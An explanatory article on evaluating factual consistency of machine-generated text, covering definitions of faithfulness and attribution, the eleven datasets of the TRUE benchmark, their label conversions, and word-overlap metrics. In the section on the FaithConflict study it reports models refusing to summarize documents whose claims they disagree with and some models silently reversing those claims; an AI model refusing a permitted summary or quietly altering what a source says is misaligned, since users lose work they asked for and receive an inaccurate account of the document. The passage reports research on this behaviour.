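# Factual consistency evaluation for generated text and the TRUE benchmark

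## What does it mean for a text to be factually consistent with its source?

Factual consistency, also called faithfulness, means that the source supports every factual statement in a text. It matters most when a language model writes from a given document. For example, a summarizer condenses a news article, a dialogue system must answer from a passage of background knowledge, given the conversation so far, and a search assistant composes a reply from documents it retrieves. Researchers call this grounded generation, and they call the document the grounding text or the source.

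Models can generate fluent text that departs from its source. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison by Or Honovich and colleagues of automatic ways to catch such errors, includes an example. The source is a news item reporting that Phyllis Schlafly, a leading American conservative, has died at her home in Missouri, aged 92. The machine-written summary gives her age as 87. It is on topic and readable, and someone who sees only the summary has no reason to doubt the number.

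The program that wrote "87" is the system. A metric is a separate program that takes the source and the summary and returns a score or a verdict on their consistency. A metric for dialogue may also take the earlier turns of the conversation, as the one in *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) does. A benchmark tests the metric. It consists of sources and generated texts that people have labeled, so that researchers can compare the metric's output with the human labels. This comparison is called meta-evaluation. TRUE is a benchmark of this kind, so a high score on it reflects how well a metric matches human labels, not whether a particular summarizer is reliable.

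### Two strict choices

*TRUE* calls a text factually consistent when all its factual information is consistent with the factual information in its source. Honovich's team narrowed this definition in two ways.

A text is judged only against its source, whether or not the source is correct. If a news item gives someone's age at death as 92, a summary that gives 92 passes, even if the newspaper got the age wrong. A detail that the item omits gets no credit for being true. TRUE justifies this rule on the grounds that truth about the "real world" is subjective and depends on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs, which is hard to accept for an age at death. The practical argument is better, because a check against one document comes to an end and two people who carry it out look at the same evidence, while a check against the world may never finish.

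The definition excludes opinions and chit-chat. This matters far more for dialogue than for news summaries, because a reply can mix a fact with a greeting, a question and a remark about the speaker. Honovich and colleagues had already argued that consistency with outside knowledge is mostly irrelevant for opinions and chit-chat. Their metric generates questions about the reply and discards any whose subject is "I" or "you".

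TRUE also uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. Including "factual" is unfortunate, because earlier work had given it a separate meaning.

### Faithfulness and factuality

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary faithful if the document supports it and factual if it is true. They called any span of words that the document does not support a hallucination, except for paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. They called a hallucination that is true a factual hallucination.

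They also sorted hallucinations by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one article in their study reports that Zac Goldsmith was selected as a candidate for mayor of London and mentions Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, but one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the source. Another system changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, and a third dated the election to 2016, which is correct but still extrinsic because the article doesn't mention the year.

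Later writers often define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently from Maynez and colleagues. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it can't be verified from the source. If the source dates an earthquake to 2020, a summary that dates it to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds an unmentioned flood contains an extrinsic one. The two sets of definitions overlap but sometimes disagree. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president but never connects them. By their definition, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has produced an intrinsic hallucination, even though the phrase is true and doesn't contradict the article.

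Maynez et al. (2020) held that hallucinations are acceptable if they make for a better summary that is factual given the document and background knowledge. They had three annotators check four systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles, along with the sentence a journalist had written to introduce each article. Depending on the system, 73 to 79 percent of the machine summaries contained a hallucination. Most of these added material, and over 90 percent of the additions were wrong. The journalists' sentences contained unsupported material about as often, in 77 percent of cases, so a test of support alone would not distinguish them from the systems' summaries. The researchers presumed the journalists' sentences to be factual and did not check whether they were true.

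### The "according to" test

A third way to describe factual consistency is as attribution. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that doesn't require a theory of hallucination. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) when a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source the system supplies.

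Before applying the test, an evaluator has to spell out what the statement means in context. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but the age follows from the dates, so the claim passes. A reply whose meaning is unclear even in context fails without being compared to the source. Questions are not judged for attribution, because only an assertion can be "according to" a source.

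Rashkin and colleagues do not judge whether a text is true, and TRUE cites their work as a precedent for its own strictness. Their instructions are stricter than TRUE's definition in one respect, because annotators had to reject any output that was misleadingly worded or lacked important context. Annotators also judged each summary as a whole, since two sentences that are each attributable to the source can convey something new together, for instance when a pronoun ends up referring to the wrong person.

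The test does not specify how much background knowledge a hearer may use. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that lists the running times of three films, *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the source does not mention that these three films make up the trilogy, so a hearer who has never heard of them could reasonably refuse to affirm the claim.

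### Entailment, contradiction and neither

Many consistency metrics use methods from an older task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. In *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the label is entailment if a reader can infer the hypothesis from the premise, contradiction if a reader can infer its negation, and neutral otherwise.

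Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,000 sentence pairs by showing workers photo captions. One example caption is "Two dogs are running through a field". The sentence "There are animals outdoors" follows from it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the caption.

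Consistency can be treated as entailment, with the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. Honovich's team pointed to textual entailment as a field that is equally strict about outside knowledge. But the instructions for this corpus were looser, because Bowman and colleagues told their workers to use only the caption "and what you know about the world". So entailment here means what an ordinary person would accept after reading the caption, and a model trained on these labels learns some tolerance for common knowledge.

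Contradiction can also be hard to judge, because it can depend on whether two sentences describe the same thing. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same boat. A summary usually purports to describe the events in its source, which removes much of this doubt, but some remains when the source is a long article about several people.

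### One source, four claims

In this example, the entire source is the news item on Schlafly, which reports that she was a leading figure in the US conservative movement and died at her home in Missouri, aged 92. The table applies the definitions above to four possible claims. The hallucination column follows Maynez and colleagues' scheme.

| Claim | NLI label | Factually consistent? | Hallucination? | Attributable? |
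|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlafly died in Missouri at the age of 92. | Entailment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schlafly died at the age of 87. | Contradiction | No | Yes, and not factual | No |
| Schlafly campaigned against the Equal Rights Amendment. | Neutral | No, on the strict reading | Yes, but factual | No |
| I had never heard of her before today. | Neutral | Exempt | Yes, if one applies the definition literally | No |

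Everyone agrees on the first claim and rejects the second. They might classify the second claim's error differently, but this doesn't affect a yes-or-no verdict. Like "Nigel", the number 87 appears nowhere in the source, so it is extrinsic when errors are classified by origin. It also contradicts the source, so it is intrinsic under the later definition.

The third claim is true and can be confirmed in biographies of Schlafly, but the source does not contain it. Maynez and colleagues would accept the claim if it improved the summary. It fails the "according to" test because the source does not support it.

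The fourth shows why TRUE needs its exemption. A personal remark has no support in a news item and needs none, but an NLI model has no label for "not a factual claim" and will tend to call it neutral. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, dealt with part of this problem. Their dialogue benchmark, BEGIN, has a category for generic replies, such as "I don't know about that", in addition to attributable and unattributable ones. They argued that a metric should not penalize an admission of ignorance as heavily as a misleading claim. TRUE's yes-or-no scheme counts BEGIN's generic replies as inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with its own exemption for chit-chat. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) uses BEGIN without the generic replies, which seems the cleaner solution.

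### Support, or only the absence of contradiction?

The third row shows a problem with TRUE's wording. In ordinary English and in logic, two statements are consistent if both can be true. Schlafly's campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment is consistent with her death at 92, so by that definition the claim should pass.

It helps to write the possibilities down. Let *D* be the source, *s* a statement and *E* outside knowledge, and read *D* ⊨ *s* as "*D* entails *s*". There are at least three standards one could apply:

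- no contradiction: *D* does not entail the negation of *s*;
- support from the source: *D* ⊨ *s*;
- support from the source and outside knowledge together: *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*.

TRUE's definition could mean either of the first two meanings, but its practice follows the second. When TRUE converted existing datasets to yes-or-no labels, it marked claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes as inconsistent. The examples at the front of the paper also treat claims as errors because they lack support. One source credits the skateboarder Rodney Mullen with inventing the kickflip but gives no date, and the faulty reply says the trick was "invented in the 60's". Another source identifies Ron Weasley as a character in the Harry Potter series, and the faulty claim is that he is a president, which the source neither supports nor rules out.

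The practice is more sensible than the wording, because under a no-contradiction rule a summarizer could invent a crowd at Schlafly's funeral, a cause of death and a last will, and still pass as long as the source mentioned none of them. *Averaging Bias* (2026) also uses a strict standard in its published instructions for an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether a text is consistent with its source. The judge must pass a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and must fail the sentence when in doubt.

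Choosing between the second and third standards is harder. The case for staying with the source is partly that the task is clearer and partly that a reader can verify a supported claim by opening one document. The 2020 finding that over 90 percent of added material was wrong used to be a further argument, because if additions are nearly always errors, a rule against all of them excludes almost no correct information.

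That argument has weakened. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labeled 2,044 summary sentences from language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. About 12 percent were fabricated, meaning that neither the source nor outside knowledge supported them. Another 9 percent were Out-Dependent, meaning that the source entailed them only in combination with outside knowledge, for which the annotators had to cite a reliable web page. Roughly two in five of the sentences that went beyond their source without contradicting it therefore had good outside backing. The comparison with 2020 is loose, since the documents differ and the earlier study counted summaries rather than sentences, but a rule against all additions now rejects a good deal of correct text.

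Some of that text hardly looks like an addition. In one of Ding and colleagues' sources, the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. The summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is a paraphrase to readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a new claim to anyone else. Ding and colleagues try to separate paraphrases from additions by treating knowledge of the language as part of reading and knowledge of the world as something extra. That distinction can be hard to draw, as it is here, and disagreement between annotators often starts there.

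Adding information from outside the source may also improve a text. Maynez and colleagues point out that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience has to take into account what that audience knows. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that correct information from outside the source could lead to better summaries. A strict standard, meanwhile, favors copying. When Rashkin and colleagues' annotators checked summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, they rated 99 percent of the interpretable outputs as fully attributable for a system that copies sentences verbatim, compared with 54 percent for the journalists' own highlights.

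The strict rule is still reasonable for a benchmark, where labels have to mean the same thing across examples. But a text labeled "unsupported" may still be true, and readers may welcome what it adds.

### When the source is wrong

The third standard has a more basic weakness: it works only when the source and outside knowledge agree, which Ding and colleagues assume. If the source is false, *D* and *E* contradict each other, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every sentence, so one has to decide whether to follow *D* or *E*.

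Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built a dataset around that decision called FaithConflict, which contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template, on average 264 words long, that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One version uses a claim that models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other uses the opposite claim, that the Sun orbits the Earth. A faithful summary of the second document reports that the study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. This summary is consistent with its source even though the claim is false, while a summary that changed the finding to say that the Earth orbits the Sun would misreport the document.

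The researchers gave both versions to 22 models and intermediate training versions, and asked for a one-sentence summary. Their measure, the FaithGap, is the rate of faithful summaries on the agreeable documents minus the rate on the disagreeable ones. Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Llama-3.1 70B summarized 95.7 percent of the agreeable documents faithfully and 69.6 percent of the disagreeable ones, a gap of 26.1 points; the smaller 8B model had a gap of 7.2. In models the researchers could track through training, the gap grew most at the stage where the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

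These percentages do not directly measure inconsistency in TRUE's sense, because Zahraei and colleagues require more than support from the source. A summary fails if it weakens "confirmed" to "claims", even though the source supports the weaker statement. A refusal to summarize also fails, even though it contains no unsupported fact. This difference matters for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the largest gap. On documents with safety-related claims, it refused 47 percent of the time and silently reversed the claim about 1 percent of the time, while one version of Tulu-3 70B reversed 47 percent of the claims. Only the reversals would clearly count as inconsistent under TRUE's definition. On the other hand, FaithConflict counts a summary as faithful if it reports the false claim and adds a clearly separate note of disagreement, so a system can be faithful and still dispute the claim.

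Reporting the source is not always the right goal. Zahraei and colleagues limit their argument to requests such as "summarize what this document claims". But someone who asks whether to drink bleach needs a correct answer, regardless of what a retrieved page recommends.

In a follow-up test, the researchers gave 19 open models a document and the claim it makes, and asked them to judge from the document alone whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This is a consistency check in NLI form. When the models disagreed with the document, they were 33 points less likely to answer correctly on safety-related topics and 13 points less likely on factual and mathematical ones. An LLM judge that behaves this way would mark a faithful summary as unfaithful because its source is false. Careful instructions may prevent this. The researchers graded the summaries using Qwen-2.5 32B,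 with a long rubric and a warning that the claim might be false on purpose. On a sample of 100 outputs, its verdicts of faithful or unfaithful always matched the majority of five human annotators.

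## How was the TRUE benchmark built?

Before TRUE, researchers who proposed a consistency metric usually built it for one task and tested it on examples they had labeled themselves. For example, *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, which generates questions from a summary and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. The researchers collected human judgments of 474 machine-written summaries, about half based on CNN and Daily Mail articles and half on BBC articles. The metric's correlation with these judgments was 0.55 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.17 for the BBC summaries, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

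A year later, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) tested QAGS on a larger set of summaries from the same two news collections and found correlations of 0.13 and roughly zero. The two studies used different summarizers, annotator instructions and methods of calculating the correlation, so it is hard to know how much of the drop is due to the metric.

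The datasets also used incompatible labels. Wang and colleagues scored each summary by the fraction of its sentences judged consistent. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) used ratings from 1 to 5. Pagnoni's annotators chose among types of error, and the first version of BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues' dialogue benchmark, had five categories.

Honovich's team argued that this piecemeal work made it difficult to compare metrics across tasks. They also objected to the usual practice of evaluating metrics by their system-level correlation with human judgments. This correlation shows whether a metric ranks summarizers in the same order as people do, but not whether it will catch a particular bad summary.

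*TRUE*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in 2022, combines eleven existing datasets. The team converted each one to pairs of a source and a text, each pair with a single yes-or-no label for factual consistency. A few months earlier, *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) had converted six datasets in much the same way, but all six consist of news summaries. TRUE also covers dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase.

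### The eleven datasets

The sizes, shares and source lengths in the table below come from *TRUE*, which measures length in tokens (roughly words). For the summarization datasets and BEGIN, the details about writers and annotators come from the original papers. Where a dataset has separate development and test portions, the table covers only the development portion, which *TRUE* uses for its main results. For example, the table counts only some of FRANK's roughly 2,250 summaries.

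Some of the dataset names are confusing. QAGS and Q² are also the names of metrics, and MNBM comes from the surname initials of Maynez and three co-authors.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Consistent | Median source length | Writers of the texts | Annotators | Consistent if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Summarization | 671 | 33.2% | 550 | Nine summarizers | Three screened crowd workers per sentence | Every sentence passes a majority vote |
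| SummEval | Summarization | 1,600 | 81.6% | 367 | 16 summarizers | Three experts (TRUE ignores the five crowd workers) | All three experts give 5 out of 5 |
| MNBM | Summarization | 2,500 | 10.2% | 287 | Four summarizers and BBC journalists | Three trained annotators | A majority finds no hallucination in the summary |
| QAGS-CNNDM | Summarization | 235 | 48.1% | 325 | One summarizer | Three crowd workers | Every sentence passes a majority vote |
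| QAGS-XSum | Summarization | 239 | 48.5% | 339 | One summarizer | Three crowd workers | Every sentence passes a majority vote |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 836 | 33.7% | 23 | Two dialogue systems | Raters, mostly one per example | The label is "entailment" |
| Q² | Dialogue | 1,088 | 57.7% | 21 | Two dialogue systems | Three authors of the Q² paper, one per reply | The original label is "consistent" |
| DialFact | Dialogue | 8,689 | 38.5% | 22 | Not stated in TRUE | Not stated in TRUE | The evidence supports the reply |
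| FEVER | Fact verification | 18,209 | 35.1% | 44 | Annotators | Annotators | The evidence supports the claim |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 63,054 | 49.9% | 26 | Mostly annotators | Annotators | The evidence supports the claim |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 8,000 | 44.2% | 21 | Programs that swap words or translate back and forth | Human raters | The label is "paraphrase" |

### Converting the summary labels

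For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers had to score above 85 percent on a qualification test, and the researchers kept checking them with artificial errors. Three workers judged each sentence in the context of the whole summary. TRUE takes the majority verdict on each sentence and counts the summary as consistent only if every sentence is judged consistent.

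TRUE treats the two QAGS datasets the same way. If two of a summary's three sentences pass, Wang and colleagues score it 0.67, while TRUE labels it inconsistent. Wang and colleagues told their annotators, also from Mechanical Turk, to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so some of the failures may have more to do with grammar than with facts.

The articles in the BBC half come from XSum, which uses each article's opening sentence as the model summary and removes it from the article. Some facts, such as first names, are lost with it. Wang and colleagues found that this made errors hard to judge, so they put the sentence back before showing the article to annotators, but Maynez and colleagues did not. In their London mayoral example, Maynez and colleagues count the year 2016 as a hallucination. It appears in the article's opening sentence, so Wang's annotators would have found support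 for it. This probably explains part of why 48.5 percent of summaries are consistent in QAGS-XSum and 10.2 percent in MNBM, although both draw on XSum. The summarizers also differed, since QAGS-XSum uses BART, a pretrained model, while three of the four systems in MNBM had no pretraining.

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers rate the same summaries. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written a senior thesis on it. At first the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowd workers did (0.41 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts then reexamined the ratings that differed by more than two points, while able to see each other's scores, and their agreement rose to 0.71. These figures cover coherence, fluency and relevance as well as consistency.

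The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the crowd's. One summary of a news item about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover repeated the word "camera" three times. The experts gave it 5 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency, apparently because they took the repetition for a factual problem. TRUE uses only the expert ratings, which seems right, and counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5.

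Laban and colleagues describe the same rule for SummEval but report that 90.6 percent of the summaries are consistent, compared with 81.6 percent in TRUE. Their version has 1,700 summaries and TRUE's has 1,600, but even if all 100 extra summaries were consistent, adding them would raise TRUE's share only to about 83 percent. Neither paper explains the rest of the gap. Either at least one team did something slightly different from what its description suggests, or the two teams started from different ratings.

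For MNBM, three annotators, fluent in English and trained in two pilot rounds, marked the words they considered hallucinated in each summary and classified each marked span as intrinsic or extrinsic. TRUE drops the spans and types and gives each summary a single label, based on whether most annotators found any hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues used a more lenient rule in their own paper, counting a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked the same word. Under that rule, about 23 percent of the summaries are faithful, averaged over the four systems and the journalists, compared with 10 percent under TRUE's rule. Roughly 330 of the 2,500 summaries are therefore labeled faithful in the original paper and inconsistent in TRUE, based on the same human annotations.

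### One summary, three rules

For example, suppose annotators A, B and C read a three-sentence summary, and each objects to a different sentence. Suppose also that annotators give a summary 4 out of 5 if they object to anything in it, and 5 otherwise.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Any error in the summary? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsupported | Supported | Supported | Yes | 4 |
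| B | Supported | Unsupported | Supported | Yes | 4 |
| C | Supported | Supported | Unsupported | Yes | 4 |
| Outcome | Passes, 2 to 1 | Passes, 2 to 1 | Passes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 3 to 0 | No 5s |

Under the FRANK rule the summary is consistent, because most annotators judge each sentence consistent. Under the MNBM rule it is inconsistent, because all three annotators think it contains an error. It also fails the SummEval rule. If B and C withdrew their objections, the summary would pass the FRANK and MNBM rules but still fail the SummEval rule, because A's score of 4 would remain. If two annotators object to the same sentence, the summary fails all three rules.

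This ordering holds for every summary. If a summary fails the FRANK rule, at least two annotators reject the same sentence. At least two annotators therefore find an error in the summary, so it also fails the MNBM rule. Any summary that fails the MNBM rule also fails the SummEval rule. The reverse doesn't hold in either case.

The gaps can be large. Take a summary with three fully supported sentences, and suppose that each annotator wrongly objects to any given sentence 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the summary gets the correct label is then:

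- FRANK: a sentence loses its vote with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so all three pass with probability 0.972³ ≈ 0.92;
- MNBM: an annotator accepts the whole summary with probability *p* = 0.9³ = 0.729, and at least two of the three do so with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.82;
- SummEval: all three accept it with probability *p*³ ≈ 0.39.

These figures overstate the problem because real annotators don't err independently and the SummEval experts revised many of their disagreements. But they still show that the harm a careless annotator does depends heavily on the rule used.

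The effect depends on the dataset. For FRANK, Laban and colleagues describe a majority vote on the whole summary, similar to the rule for MNBM. Yet their paper and TRUE both report that 33.2 percent of the summaries are consistent. Either the choice of rule hardly matters for FRANK, or both teams worked from the same converted labels.

### Dialogue, claims and paraphrases

The other six datasets are simpler to convert because each example already has one label, but interpreting the labels is less straightforward, especially for dialogue.

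TRUE uses the first version of BEGIN, a dataset of replies written by two language models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations based on Wikipedia passages. Raters answered several questions about each reply on a five-point scale, and Dziri and colleagues turned the answers into one of five labels: entailment, contradiction, hallucination, off-topic or generic. TRUE counts only entailment as consistent, so generic replies count as inconsistent even though TRUE exempts chit-chat from its consistency requirement.

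Personal remarks raise a similar problem. Dziri's procedure labels a reply as a hallucination if the rater finds personal experiences or opinions in it, unless it is already generic or off-topic. In one example, the system answers a question about cheerleading by saying it has long experience cheering for its team at the Olympics. *TRUE* exempts personal statements too, but the conversion labels this reply inconsistent. A metric that ignores personal remarks, as TRUE's definition suggests it should, can therefore lose points on BEGIN. For DialFact, by contrast, Honovich's team left out personal replies and used only those that contain something to verify.

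Dziri and colleagues later rebuilt BEGIN with about 12,000 replies, three annotators for each reply and three categories. In a pilot study, they had tried to separate contradictions, hallucinations and off-topic replies, but found the boundaries too hard to define. The distinction matters little for TRUE, which treats all three as inconsistent. However, most labels in the older version were decided by one person.

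The labels in the Q² dataset come from three of the Q² paper's authors, who divided the replies among themselves. TRUE keeps their labels unchanged. It also tests the Q² metric on this dataset, which the metric's developers had labeled to evaluate it.

DialFact, FEVER and VitaminC classify each statement by whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient to decide. TRUE counts supported statements as consistent and the other two groups as inconsistent. If a DialFact reply needs several pieces of evidence, TRUE joins them into one source. The original FEVER task also required systems to find the evidence in Wikipedia, but TRUE uses a version that supplies it.

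VitaminC is based on Wikipedia edits. Annotators saw a sentence before and after an edit and wrote two claims, one that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and one that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes. For example, if an edit raises a town's population from 9,000 to 11,000, one claim could be that the town has fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. The same claim appears with two nearly identical sources and opposite labels, so a metric can't succeed by judging how plausible the claim sounds. Where an edit produced no contradiction, annotators wrote claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

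Unlike the other datasets in TRUE, PAWS is labeled for paraphrase rather than factual consistency. Paraphrases must entail each other, while consistency only requires the source to entail the text. Every paraphrase is therefore consistent, but a sentence that isn't a paraphrase may be too. For example, "Phyllis Schlafly has died" is consistent with the news item about her death at 92, but it isn't a paraphrase because it omits her age and where she died.

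Honovich's team acknowledged this, but they included PAWS because its creators had built it so that the sentences in non-paraphrase pairs usually contradict each other. In one pair, the original says that Tommy Lee produced some tracks and that Michael Beinhorn plays drums on them, and the other sentence reverses the roles. Sentence lengths support the team's argument. The first and second sentences in the pairs both have a median of 21 words, so one is unlikely to be a shortened version of the other. PAWS is also a hard test for any metric that counts shared words, because word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.938 for paraphrases and 0.934 for other pairs. Some labels could still be wrong, and all of these errors would be consistent sentences that TRUE marks as inconsistent.

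### What the collection consists of

The eleven datasets contain about 105,000 examples. VitaminC accounts for 60 percent of them, and VitaminC and FEVER together account for 77 percent. The five summarization datasets, which are closest to the problem that motivated most of this research, contribute 5 percent.

This imbalance matters less because TRUE scores each dataset separately, so VitaminC, with 63,000 examples, and QAGS-CNNDM, with 235, each count as one dataset. When Honovich's team combined the data to study the effect of source length, they left out VitaminC so that it wouldn't distort the results. Pooling all eleven datasets would mostly test a metric on Wikipedia edits, because most of the examples would come from VitaminC.

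Most of the texts in TRUE were not produced by text generation systems. Summarizers and the dialogue systems in BEGIN and Q² produced about 6,700, or 6 percent. If all of DialFact came from dialogue systems too, the share would still be under 15 percent. Even MNBM includes 500 sentences by journalists. People who deliberately write false claims may not make the same mistakes as a summarization model. FEVER's claims are also short, with a median length of eight words, so a good score on it isn't strong evidence of how well a metric evaluates machine-written summaries.

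How well a metric performs also depends on the kind of system that generated the text. Pagnoni and colleagues found that on CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS and two metrics trained on artificial errors agreed more closely with human judgments for older summarizers than for pretrained ones. They suggested that the artificial errors resemble the older systems' mistakes. The newest summarizers in TRUE date from around 2019 and 2020, so the benchmark is of little use for studying the errors of current language models.

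The share of examples labeled consistent ranges from 10.2 percent in MNBM to 81.6 percent in SummEval. A program that always answers "inconsistent" would be right about 90 percent of the time on MNBM but less than 20 percent of the time on SummEval. Plain accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare metrics across the datasets, and TRUE mainly uses a measure that doesn't depend on the share of consistent examples.

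The types of summaries explain the difference between the two percentages better than the strictness of the labeling does, since SummEval has the stricter rule. XSum summaries condense an article into a single new sentence, which encourages made-up details. Several of the SummEval systems copy sentences directly from the article, and the experts gave those systems average consistency ratings of at least 4.97 out of 5.

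The eleven datasets are also less varied than their number suggests. Five contain summaries of news articles from CNN, the Daily Mail or the BBC, and the other six are based on Wikipedia. Honovich's team left out the part of PAWS that comes from the question-and-answer site Quora. Pagnoni and colleagues took their CNN and Daily Mail summaries from Fabbri's collection and their XSum summaries from Maynez's, with the same four systems that appear in MNBM. Some summaries are therefore probably in TRUE twice, with labels from different annotators. Pagnoni's annotators found errors in 92 percent of the XSum summaries, which is similar to the roughly 90 percent of MNBM that is inconsistent under TRUE's rule.

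Sources are also longer in the summarization datasets, where the median is between 287 and 550 words. In the other datasets it is between 21 and 44 words, usually one or two sentences. TRUE therefore mostly tests comparisons between two short passages, with a small set of examples that use much longer documents.

All the data in TRUE is in English, and both the source and the generated text are plain text. Honovich's team left other languages, images, and text generated from structured data such as tables to future work. A metric that does well on TRUE could still fail on a company report written from a spreadsheet.

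### Yes or no, or types of error?

*TRUE* gives several reasons for reducing every annotation to yes or no. Most of the existing datasets had no labels for types of error, so a common scheme had to be simple. Binary labels also suit the practical task of filtering out unfaithful texts, and Rashkin and colleagues had recommended binary judgments for human evaluation of attribution. Honovich's team also argued that grounded generation was still at an early stage, and that in machine translation, detailed error labels had proved useful only after years of progress made coarse ones insufficient.

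Pagnoni and colleagues had made the opposite case a year earlier. A binary label treats a summary with one wrong date like one that is invented from start to finish, and it gives the developer of a summarizer nothing to work on. They proposed seven types of error in three groups:

- within a statement: the wrong relation (a regulator "rejected" a vaccine that it had approved), the wrong participants, or the wrong circumstances, such as the date;
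- between statements: a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing, or a false link in time or causation;
- statements that can't be verified: information that the article lacks, or grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning.

Sorting errors by type revealed differences that a total would hide. Of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, 62 percent of those from Bottom-Up, an older system, contained an error, compared with 23 percent for BERTSum and 27 percent for BART, both pretrained systems. Most of the improvement was in errors within a statement, so errors between statements made up a larger proportion of those that remained. The metrics also missed different types of error. FactCC, a classifier trained on artificial errors, was the best at catching errors within a statement but nearly useless for those between statements.

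Pagnoni's team also claimed that the typology makes the yes-or-no decision more objective. The majority vote of their crowd workers agreed with an expert at 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while an earlier study with three crowd workers had reached 0.65. But the team also screened, trained and continuously tested its workers, so the typology may explain only part of the improvement. Among themselves, the workers reached 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 on the type of error in sentences that all three considered wrong. A benchmark that scored metrics on the exact type would therefore have rather unreliable labels.

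A binary scheme was sensible for combining eleven finished datasets, but it makes less sense for new ones. *TRUE* encourages dataset creators to adopt it, although it also accepts more detailed schemes that come with a rule for converting them to binary labels. Error types can always be reduced to a binary label, but recovering them from that label requires labeling the data again. The comparison with machine translation is also dated. When nine summaries in ten contained an error, counting the bad ones was informative enough. In Ding and colleagues' 2025 data, about 12 percent of the sentences from recent models were fabricated, so it matters more which kinds of errors remain.

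TRUE's yes-or-no labels don't distinguish statements that contradict the evidence from those that merely lack support. Honovich's team could have kept this distinction with little extra work, because BEGIN, DialFact, FEVER and VitaminC, which together supply 86 percent of TRUE's examples, already label the two separately. A developer could then see whether a metric misses contradictions or only flags too few unsupported additions, which some readers would welcome.

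## How do the metrics compared in TRUE work?

*TRUE* compares about a dozen metrics. None of them is an LLM judge, because the study dates from early 2022. The metrics differ in what they compare (words, sentences or answers to questions) and in how they combine many small comparisons into one score.

Suppose each metric checks a short text against a source. The source reads, "The Alder Museum opened in 1974. It holds 300 paintings by local artists. Entry is free on Sundays." The text reads, "The Alder Museum opened in 1974. Entry is free on Mondays." The source supports the year but not the day. Under most of TRUE's labels, one unsupported part makes the whole text inconsistent, so this text fails.

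### Word overlap

Token F1 counts shared words. The text has 11 words and the source has 18, and they share 10. Precision, the share of the text's words that also occur in the source, is 10/11, or 0.91. Recall, the share of the source's words that also occur in the text, is 10/18, or 0.56. F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.69. If the text had the correct word, "Sundays", it would score 0.76, so the error lowers the score by only 0.07.

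An accurate paraphrase scores much lower than the text with the wrong day. "The Alder Museum dates from 1974. Visitors pay nothing to enter on Sundays" shares only six words with the source and scores 0.39.

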